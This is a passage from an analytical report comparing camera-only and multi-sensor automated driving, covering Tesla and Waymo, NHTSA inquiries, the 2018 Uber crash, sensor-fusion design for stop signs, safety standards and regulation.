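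Drivers typically reported that their cars lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at motorway speeds. That ranges from gentle braking at about 1.5 m/s² (10 mph in three seconds) to emergency braking at about 9 m/s² (20 mph in one second). Most drivers pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not leave their lanes or stop completely. NHTSA closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but added that closing it was not a finding that no defect exists.

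The evidence about radar is suggestive but limited. NHTSA reports that some of Tesla's complaint and field data "aligned with" the change from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. Many of the complaints also described sunny roads with shadows, which can mislead a camera but do not reflect radar waves. But complaints also rose after a recall, news reports and the opening of the inquiry, so publicity may explain part of the increase.

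Radar also causes false alarms by producing ghost targets, and a radar that can't measure height may mistake a bridge over the road for an obstacle on it. Determining whether removing radar made phantom braking more common overall would require the rate per mile before and after the change, with the software otherwise the same. NHTSA has not published such figures.

In early 2022, Tesla released two software updates aimed at the problem. Reported incidents later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. This is some evidence that software can reduce the problem without radar, but owners may simply have stopped reporting something they had become used to.

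Phantom braking seems to be far more common than crashes in fog and far less harmful per incident, although the two inquiries counted different things. Stopping on a fast road can still be deadly. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports on two fatal crashes in which a Tesla was stationary in a live lane with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons for the stops, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a sensor error caused either one.

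The two problems are also connected, because raising the threshold for braking reduces false alarms but increases misses. In its July letter, NHTSA asked how each FSD update since April 2023 had reduced false braking in poor visibility, and whether the update had changed the number of hazards that FSD missed. If Tesla reduced braking for shadows by making the cars less likely to brake for faint shapes, it might have made the fog problem worse, though no published evidence shows that it did.

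### Tesla's case for cameras alone

Tesla removed radar from its cars in 2021 and ultrasonic sensors, which measure short distances with sound, in 2022, according to Electrek (2026). Tesla makes four arguments for removing them, and each has some merit.

The first concerns conflicting readings. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes a post in which Musk wrote that radar worsened the ratio of useful signal to noise. He has also argued that when radar or LiDAR conflicts with the cameras, the software can't reliably determine which is right, and that this adds risk. The earlier stop sign example showed that this is a real problem. But if a camera misses a car in fog, removing the radar leaves that error in place and takes away the conflicting reading that might have revealed it.

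The strength of this argument depends on how good the radar is, and Musk may accept that. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of Electrek's reporting, describes a private message in which he agreed that high-resolution radar with cameras would be better than cameras alone, but reportedly added that no suitable radar existed at the time. This account is third-hand, but it suggests that he objected to the radars then available rather than to radar in general.

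Musk's second argument is that people drive by eye, so cameras should be enough. Human drivers show that vision can support driving at a human level. But they still crash in fog and sun glare, even though they slow down or shade their eyes, so their example doesn't show that cameras are enough for a car meant to be much safer than a person.

Cost is the third argument. In 2019, Musk called LiDAR units "expensive sensors that are unnecessary" (Fortune, 2025). A cheap system could go into millions of ordinary cars, where it might prevent more crashes than a better system in a few thousand taxis. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, replied in August 2026 that each of Waymo's six hardware generations had cut the price drastically. He called the current sensor price "a number that has a fairly short shelf life".

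Finally, Tesla argues that its cars can learn from the miles its fleet drives. In one of the posts that NHTSA listed, Tesla wrote that the fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, which lets FSD react safely to rare situations. At that rate, the fleet covers 220 million miles, roughly the total for Waymo's driverless cars, in about 26 hours. This driving should help the software recognise unusual objects and learn to slow down in fog. It helps less when glare has erased a car from the image, because the recording then contains no trace of the car. Engineers also have to find the relevant moments in the recordings, and Tesla told NHTSA that gaps in its labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently.

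Tesla's side argued in February 2026 that self-driving "is not a sensor problem, it's an AI problem", because the cameras already supply enough information (quoted in Finviz, 2026). NHTSA's inquiry may help to show whether they do so in glare, fog and dust.

### Waymo's case for three kinds of sensor

Dolgov accepts part of this. In a talk at Y Combinator's Startup School, he called cameras alone a reasonable choice for a driver-assistance product or for roughly matching human performance. He objects to relying on them in cars with no driver, which have to be much safer. He said that with weak sensing, the safety curve "flattens out way too early", according to Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short*.

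He described progress as adding nines. A system that handles 99% of situations correctly has two nines, one that handles 99.9% has three, and each further nine cuts failures to a tenth. A demonstration might need one nine, a driver-assistance product a few, and a driverless car carrying children many more. On this view, a camera-only system could improve quickly for years and still level off before it is reliable enough for a driverless car. Fast progress at Tesla would therefore not refute Dolgov, but Waymo has not published a curve showing where camera-only performance levels off.

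Dolgov also said that the sensors are "not backups to each other" and that combining them gives a far better view than any one of them. Waymo (2026), however, describes its view of the world as "redundant". The two descriptions are compatible if the sensors usually contribute different information but can partly stand in for each other after a fault. Dolgov gave the example of a car whose wipers caught a tree branch, which covered a camera. According to TechRadar, the car used its other sensors to drive itself back to the depot. This illustrates how separate sensors can help after a physical fault, but it is a single case that the company chose to tell.

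Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that when Waymo trained its own models, visibility was far better with all three kinds of sensor than with one or more removed. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo executive, added that AI can do little about something it can't see. This comparison is more direct than any crash record, but Waymo has released too little detail for others to judge it. CRN's results showed that a network that loses a sensor can do worse than one built without it, so a fair test would compare Waymo's full system with the best camera-only system engineers could build.

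Waymo also argues from experience, writing that "the data is clear" after more than 200 million miles. Those miles support the claim that a car with three kinds of sensor can work at a large scale, but they can't show that a camera-only car would have failed, because Waymo did not drive them with cameras alone.

### Tempe, 2018

An older crash shows that good sensors are not enough. In March 2018, an Uber test car with cameras, radar and LiDAR struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and that its LiDAR detected her soon after the radar did.

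The software's classification of the pedestrian kept changing between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. Each time it changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it had no track from which to predict that she was crossing into the car's path. Uber had also not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside a crossing.

The software detected the danger about 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking to avoid sudden stops for false alarms, and the delay took up most of the remaining time. The safety driver, who was supposed to take over, had been looking at a phone.

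The Uber car was travelling at about 44 mph and was roughly 110 metres away when its radar first detected the pedestrian. Hard braking from that speed takes about 28 metres, so the car had about four times the distance it needed to stop. Another sensor feeding the same software would probably have changed nothing. The crash is weak evidence about modern systems, since Uber's software was an early test version. But it shows that counting the sensors that detected a hazard can greatly overstate a car's protection when they all depend on one program to interpret the hazard and one rule to act on it.

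The same caution applies to the Tesla crashes. Radar would probably have returned an echo from some of the vehicles that FSD missed in fog or glare, but software could still have discarded the echo, for instance because it matched nothing in the camera image.

### Comparing the two fleets

If sensors made a large difference, it might show up in the companies' crash records. The table shows what the companies have reported.

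| | Waymo, driverless | Tesla, driverless | Tesla FSD (Supervised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | cameras, LiDAR, radar | cameras | cameras |
| Human driver in the car | no | no | yes |
| Distance | about 220 million miles | 380,000 miles | NHTSA has asked for monthly totals |
| Company's safety claim | makes roads safer | "zero notable incidents" | seven or ten times safer than human driving |

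The driverless distances come from Carscoops (2026). Tesla's head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, presented the 380,000 miles as support for using only cameras. DSHR's Blog (2026) objects that Tesla decides which incidents are "notable" and that the distance is less than 0.2% of what Waymo had driven by March.

The statistics support that objection. By the figures given earlier, human drivers have a fatal accident about once in 30 million miles. An average driver would have almost a 99% chance of covering Tesla's 380,000 driverless miles without a fatal accident, and a driver ten times as dangerous would still have about an 88% chance. Even if Tesla had counted every incident of some less serious kind and found none, the true rate of such incidents could plausibly be as high as one in 127,000 miles. Human drivers would have about seven fatal accidents over Waymo's 220 million miles, so Waymo's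 record, unlike Tesla's driverless record, is long enough to provide some evidence about serious crashes.

FSD (Supervised) has covered far more miles, but a human driver prevents many of its errors from becoming crashes. Suppose a supervised system makes one dangerous error every 10,000 miles and the driver catches 99% of these errors. It would then crash once every million miles. A driverless system that makes one such error every 500,000 miles, with no driver to catch it, would crash twice as often, even though it makes one-fiftieth as many errors.

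Supervision can also fail. On October 13, 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of a Californian motorway and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. Digital Trends reports that the driver told investigators he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active. Even if it was, the cause might have been a perception error, a planning error or a driver-monitoring system that failed to detect that he was asleep.

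Two equally safe systems can have different crash rates because they drive different routes at different speeds. If both have four crashes per million miles on city streets and one per million on motorways, a system that drives 90% of its miles in the city has 3.7 crashes per million miles overall, while one that drives 90% on motorways has 1.3. Waymo says its experience is concentrated in the dense centres of more than ten cities, with a growing network of motorways, while Tesla owners use FSD on a much wider range of roads.

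The companies also count crashes differently. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), members of Congress pointed out that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that reports it, so the worst crashes may be missing from Tesla's data. They also asked NHTSA about Tesla's five-second disengagement window. NHTSA's visibility inquiry includes crashes in which FSD was engaged at any point in the last 15 seconds. If a driver disengages FSD eight seconds before impact, NHTSA's inquiry can include the crash while Tesla's count leaves it out. Thirumalai himself said in 2025 that nobody could compare Waymo statistically with another system because the companies lacked comparable safety measures.

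Software changes faster than sensors do. Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD in November 2026 and claimed "25x better handling of safety critical cases", according to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026). If Tesla's own figure were even partly right, the crash record of an older version would be a poor guide to what the same cameras can now achieve.

The dispute matters more now that Tesla has cars in which nobody can take over. In September 2026, it began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Nearly 1,000 Tesla Cybercabs* (2026) reports that NHTSA is auditing how Tesla certified that the car meets safety standards, which is a separate question from whether its cameras are good enough.

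Tesla may hold the best existing evidence on what radar adds. It sold similar cars with and without radar around 2021, when it began removing the sensor, and NHTSA has asked for its poor-visibility tests from before and after the change. Any differences might come partly from the software, which Tesla changed at the same time. A better-controlled test would replay the same drives through two systems, each designed and trained for its own sensors, then compare them on a closed track in real fog and low sun.

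## Design choices and their costs

The Uber car in Tempe detected a pedestrian with two sensors but still hit her because of how its software handled the readings. A designer who adds a data source therefore also has to decide what the car does when that source provides no data or conflicts with the others. Most of these decisions come up at a single junction.

### One stop sign, three sources

Suppose a car approaches a junction in town at 50 km/h. Its camera looks for signs, and its map lists a stop sign there. A tag 60 metres before the stop line holds a signed radio code that reads "stop at this junction". The table gives one workable set of responses, though no standard prescribes them. A dash means the source gives no reading.

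| Case | Camera | Map | Code | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | stop | stop | stop | Stops at the line |
| Code silent | stop | stop | – | Stops; reports the tag if the map lists one |
| Camera silent | – | stop | stop | Stops; reports a hidden or missing sign |
| Map disagrees | stop | no sign | stop | Stops; reports the map as out of date |
| Camera disagrees | 45 limit | stop | stop | Stops; reports the sign for inspection |
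| Map and code disagree with the camera | stop | no sign | 45 limit | Brakes gently and stops |
| Only the map has a sign | – | stop | – | Slows to 20 km/h and looks for a stop line |
| Only the code has a sign | – | no sign | stop | Slows to 20 km/h and looks for a stop line |

The system accepts "stop" whenever two sources indicate it. It also accepts "stop" from the camera alone, even though a majority vote would overrule the camera, because only the camera observes the road's current state. For example, a crew may have put up a temporary stop sign for roadworks that neither the map nor the tag includes.

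If only the map or only the code indicates a stop, the car just slows down. At 20 km/h it can stop within about 8 metres, even with gentle braking and a half-second delay, so it can wait for a closer look. If the map shows a motorway with no junction nearby, the car should report a lone "stop" code and drive on without slowing.

### What silence means when few signs have codes

In the table, a silent reader is never a reason to drive through. As calculated earlier, silence is almost no evidence that there is no stop sign when only one stop sign in ten has a tag. Even when nine in ten have tags, a reader that detects 95% of them is silent at 14.5% of stop signs. Silence then favours "no stop sign" by at most 7 to 1, compared with the camera's 98 to 1 in the earlier example.

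A map of which signs have tags does not change how the car responds. If the car gets no signal from a tag listed on the map, the tag may only be broken, and the car still has to stop.

A network trained on data from a pilot town where every stop sign has a radio tag may learn that the absence of a code means there is no stop sign, even if nobody programs that rule. It may then miss untagged stop signs in the next town. Deleting codes at random during training should help, as deleting camera and LiDAR data at random helps networks cope when those sensors are missing.

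### Combining early, combining late, or both

Suppose fog leaves the camera with a reddish blur that favours a stop sign by 3 to 1, and the radio reader picks up a damaged message that favours "stop" by 8 to 1. If each source can report a sign only at odds of 20 to 1 or better, neither reports anything under late fusion. Suppose instead that the software combines the evidence before applying that threshold. If the odds start even and the errors are independent, the combined odds are 24 to 1 and the car stops.

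That is the best argument for combining early, but doing so is a problem for radio codes because the car can't check the signature on a damaged message. If it accepts damaged messages as weak evidence, a forger can imitate a badly received "stop" without the road authority's key. It therefore seems sensible to combine the camera, LiDAR and radar early or at mid-level, and to add the code only after the software has verified it.

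Late fusion keeps each source's conclusion separate, so the car can detect when sources disagree. A joint model might give a 60% probability of a stop sign because all its sources are unsure, or because two confident sources contradict a third. In the first case, the car should get closer and look again. In the second, one source is probably broken or under attack, and someone should find out which one. Separate conclusions also let the car report a dead tag or an outdated map entry, which it can't do from a single probability. A joint model may also fail completely without its main sensor, as BEVFusion did without LiDAR.

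A hybrid runs a joint model for normal driving alongside a simpler, separate check. At this junction, the check could be a small program that reads only the map and verified codes. If both list a stop sign and the joint model plans to drive through, the check brakes the car. It can add a stop but cannot cancel one, so if it fails silently, the car is no more likely to miss a sign than with the joint model alone.

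The drawback is more false alarms. If the check wrongly stops a car at one junction in 10,000, a car that passes 50 junctions a day would stop needlessly about once every 200 days. Its owner might tolerate that, but a fleet of a million cars would make 5,000 needless stops a day.

全国汽车标准化技术委员会's *《智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求》（征求意见稿）编制说明* (2025) describes a draft Chinese national standard that requires cars with driver assistance to have automatic emergency braking as well, and forbids the driver-assistance system to interrupt it. In the track tests, a car still passes if it avoids a collision only because its emergency braking activates, so a pass doesn't show that the driver-assistance system detected the obstacle. How much protection the emergency braking adds depends on how separate the two systems are, since braking that uses the same camera has the same blind spots.

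### What to do when the sources disagree

A car has four basic responses to a disagreement, and somebody who can cause disagreements can turn each of them against traffic.

| Response | Suits | How somebody could abuse it | What limits the abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the stricter reading | Low speeds, where a needless stop does little harm | A false "stop" delays every car | Authentication; a map of junctions |
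| Slow down | Conflicts that a closer look can settle | Repeated conflicts turn a street into a slow zone | Return to normal speed after the junction |
| Stop and wait | Faults that make further driving unsafe | One lasting conflict blocks the lane | A time limit |
| Hand over to a person | An alert driver with time to act | Many conflicts at once overload the people | A car that can reach a safe place alone |

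A false stop-sign code can cause a long queue. Suppose 900 cars an hour use a lane, and every car obeys the code and needs six seconds to stop and clear the spot. The lane then handles only 600 cars an hour, so the queue grows by 300 cars, or about two kilometres, every hour.

Stopping and waiting for the conflict to clear is worse, because the first car blocks the lane until somebody removes the tag or overrides the software. At a junction, a car can avoid this by obeying the stricter reading. A stop sign requires a driver to stop once, give way and continue, so the car can drive on even if the conflict is unresolved.

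Handing control to the driver can take longer than the time available before a junction. Under the 2025 Chinese draft, the car must warn a driver who looks away within 5 seconds, give a stronger warning within another 3, and demand that the driver take control within another 5. It must begin its own risk-reducing stop within a further 10. These upper limits add up to 23 seconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 320 metres in that time. If a conflict appears when the car is 60 metres from the line, the car will reach the line in 4.3 seconds.

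A driverless taxi can ask remote staff for help instead, but their number is limited. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), Shanghai's rules for tests and demonstrations require one remote safety officer per vehicle by default, or one for up to three with approval. An operator must also send people to an immobilised driverless vehicle within 15 minutes. The guide's compiler used language models and warns that it is not authoritative. If one false code stops three cars that share an officer, two have to wait. China's draft standard for more automated cars therefore did not let highly automated systems rely on remote help to do the driving, according to Global China EV's *Lidar mandate in China's first L3/L4 self-driving standard for 2027 debunked* (2026).

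At this junction, the car should probably slow gently as soon as the sources conflict, then stop once if they still conflict at the line. It can ask for help meanwhile without depending on it. It should also report the conflict so that a crew can remove a false tag or repair a sign.

A carmaker can't simply make the car stop whenever its perception is uncertain. The Chinese draft requires driver-assistance systems to aim to avoid stopping and waiting, or braking hard, without a reason. If a car does so in the road test, the laboratory checks the carmaker's design documents to decide whether the car still complies.

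### What the three sources still share

The camera, map and code may depend on the same parts in the car, even if the design appears to separate them well. The camera and the radio reader often use the same battery, so a voltage dip can restart both. If one computer processes all three sources, a single software crash makes them all unavailable. A shared clock can also make correct readings appear to conflict. If it timestamps a camera frame 0.3 seconds late while the car is travelling at 50 km/h, the software places the sign about 4 metres from its true position and may treat it as a different sign from the one on the map.

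Calibration errors have a similar effect. If a camera is turned even slightly, the car may assign a distant sign to the wrong lane. Some cars calibrate one sensor against another, so an error in the reference sensor passes to the other, and the two agree even though both are wrong.

Shared data are harder to notice than shared wiring. A supplier that builds its map from car camera images may copy a camera's misreading into the map. Using the map to label training images passes the map's errors to the camera software. The map and the code may also both come from the road authority's sign database. If one entry in 1,000 is wrong there, the map and the code are wrong together at one junction in 1,000, far more often than if they came from separate records. The table treats the two as separate confirmation, so a designer should find out where each supplier gets its data before relying on their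 agreement.

The map and the code's location check also share the car's satellite position.

ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions, includes a procedure called dependent-failure analysis for finding such links. It covers common-cause failures and cascading failures, in which one part's fault makes another fail. Engineers list the parts that must be independent for the safety argument to hold, then look for anything that couples them. The types of coupling suggested in the standard include shared resources, shared inputs, identical components and the same physical environment. In this design, the battery is a shared resource and the sign database a shared input. For each link, the engineers either show that it can't plausibly defeat both parts or add a safeguard, such as a second power supply, and verify that the safeguard works.

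The analysis matters because ISO 26262 lets a carmaker meet one very strict safety requirement with two parts built to less strict requirements only if those parts are sufficiently independent. But the analysis relies mostly on engineering judgement and does not produce a measured value of c, the dependence factor that determined how much road testing three subsystems would need.

Under ISO 21448, engineers look for triggering conditions, such as heavy spray, that expose a weakness in a system with no fault. They then have to reduce the risk from known conditions and search for unknown ones. To apply this to separate sources, they can list which ones each condition affects. Snow can hide a sign from the camera without affecting the map or the tag, while a change to a junction's layout may leave both the map and the code out of date.

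ISO/SAE 21434 covers attacks, which are not the main subject of the other two standards. A carmaker that assigns the three analyses to separate teams could miss combinations of problems, such as a forged code at a junction where glare has already blinded the camera.

Regulators are starting to require this work. Validas' *China Makes ISO 26262 Mandatory for L2 Vehicles* reports that the final Chinese driver-assistance standard makes both ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434 compulsory, while the UN regulation for similar systems does not explicitly refer to ISO 26262. Validas sells help with such compliance, so it has an interest in the change. Under the 2025 draft, a test laboratory reviews the carmaker's safety analyses and injects faults while the system is running. The carmaker also has to explain how the system stays safe in conditions the car can't measure. For example, if heavy dust is outside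 the system's limits but the car can't measure visibility, the system could be designed not to activate when something blocks the sensors or lane markings are visible only over a short distance.

### What the parts cost and who pays

Suppliers usually negotiate prices privately with each carmaker, so reliable public figures are scarce. The Chinese manufacturer Hesai said in late 2024 that its ATX LiDAR for ordinary cars would cost under $200 in 2025. Driverless taxis need several units with longer range and all-round coverage, which cost more. Ram Machness, chief executive of the radar maker Arbe, told Motor1 in *Tesla a supprimé le radar, mais certains veulent le rétablir* that he expects most systems to rely on cameras and high-resolution radar, with LiDAR added in the most sophisticated ones, such as driverless taxis. He gave no prices, and his company has a commercial interest in wider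 use of radar.

With radio codes, the readers in cars could cost far more than the tags on signs. Suppose, using invented figures, that a town has 10,000 signs and 100,000 cars, that fitting a tag costs $50 including labour, and that a reader adds $200 to the cost of a car. The tags would cost $500,000 in total and the readers $20 million. If cars could instead read a panel on each sign with the radar they already have, the town could spend up to $2,050 per panel before the total exceeded that of tags and readers. Radar-readable signs may therefore be cheaper overall even if each one costs far more than a tagged sign, provided that ordinary car radars can read them.

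On the same figures, neither the town nor the carmaker wants to go first. If only 1,000 cars have readers, the town spends $500 on tags for each car that can use them. With 50,000 such cars, it spends $10 per car. If 5% of signs have tags, a carmaker's $200 reader helps at one sign in twenty, and the car still needs a camera good enough for the other nineteen. Once the tags are up, they also help competitors that waited to add readers.

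Waiting for code readers to become common could take years, because cars last a long time. Snyder and colleagues put the average life of an American car at about 15 years and cited a forecast that only 15% of vehicles on the road would have partial automation 15 years later. That forecast now looks too low, at least for China, where 70% of new passenger cars sold in 2026 had combined driver assistance, according to Science and Technology Daily's *National Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems Released* (2026). If one car in fifteen is replaced each year, that rate of sales raises the share of cars on the road with driver assistance by almost five percentage points a year. But driver assistance does not include a code reader. Even if every new car had one starting tomorrow, it would take over seven years for half the cars on the road to have one.

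The road authority would normally own and maintain the codes, since its crews already look after the signs. The codes are harder to maintain than ordinary signs because an inspector can see faded paint but needs a reader to detect a dead tag. The authority also needs a list of codes shared across states, because a carmaker would not want to support a separate list for each set of sign designs. Snyder and colleagues counted only 23 American states that had adopted the federal designs unchanged, while the other 27 had their own supplements, which could mean 28 lists.

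Liability may make both sides cautious. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, a draft Chinese traffic law would hold the manufacturer responsible for violations committed while automated driving is active, unless it proves that the system was not to blame. This would give carmakers a reason to want more information about stop signs, but also a reason not to depend on tags that somebody else maintains.

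The deadlock is easiest to break where one party benefits early. Tags worked well enough for sign inventories in the Florida street tests, so an authority could install them to keep track of its signs and let cars use them later. Roadworks are another candidate because they change too quickly for maps, and Snyder and colleagues tested their barcodes there. A driverless taxi company could pay for codes at the few hundred junctions it uses most. China is using central planning, with new standards for roadside computing devices due to take effect in February 2027, but these are recommendations and don't oblige anybody to install the equipment.

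### What the rules require

Most new rules for automated driving specify how safe the car must be and leave the choice of sensors to the manufacturer. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving in June 2026. They centre on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft global technical regulation set no numerical performance limits, mandated no specific technology, and let each country decide how much to adopt into its own law.

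A companion text, draft UN Regulation No. 185, provides for the formal approval of vehicles with automated driving systems. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of it on July 30, and it takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. Nonbinding draft guidance from November would expressly allow a system to combine sensor readings with map data while driving. Neither the regulation nor the guidance settles how many sources of data a car needs. A manufacturer could use a dependent-failure analysis to argue for three kinds of sensor, or test results to argue that cameras are enough.

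China has gone further in making such rules compulsory. Its standard for conditionally and highly automated cars applies to new types from July 1, 2027, and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Gasgoo's *L3 Mandate to Add Millimeter-Wave Radar* reports that the draft standard set performance thresholds, including coverage 9 metres to each side and a forward detection distance that rises with speed. It found no clause requiring radar in conditionally automated cars or LiDAR in highly automated ones, contrary to a rumour that spread in June 2026. The draft did require redundancy, but for steering, braking, power and control, so that a single fault would not prevent a safe response. Cheng (2026), in *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles*, describes the final standard in terms of safety management, testing and driver monitoring, and mentions no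 list of sensors.

The United States had no federal regulation specifically for automated driving systems when Sidley reviewed the field in March 2026. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against general safety standards. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in Congress in February, would expand NHTSA's authority and replace state rules with a federal framework.

The New Jersey Legislature's *Senate Committee Substitute for Senate, No. 1677* (2026), which a committee adopted in May, would set up a three-year pilot programme for fully automated vehicles. Each vehicle would need a camera system and "two distinct sensing modalities" that can detect and track obstacles if the cameras fail, until the vehicle has reached a safe state. According to The Next Web's *New Jersey could ban Tesla’s Robotaxi with one line about sensors*, this means LiDAR and radar in practice, which would exclude Tesla's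 current cars. Tesla has asked residents to oppose the bill, arguing in *Contact Members of the New Jersey Legislature to Oppose S. 1677* that it would drive investment to other states.

The New Jersey wording requires three kinds of sensor, and the other two must still work when the cameras fail. Having a second sensor on board does not guarantee this, as the camera-radar detector CRN lost most of its accuracy without cameras. However, the requirement covers only obstacles. A map entry or a radio code would not count towards it, and a car could comply even if its camera were the only sensor able to read a stop sign.
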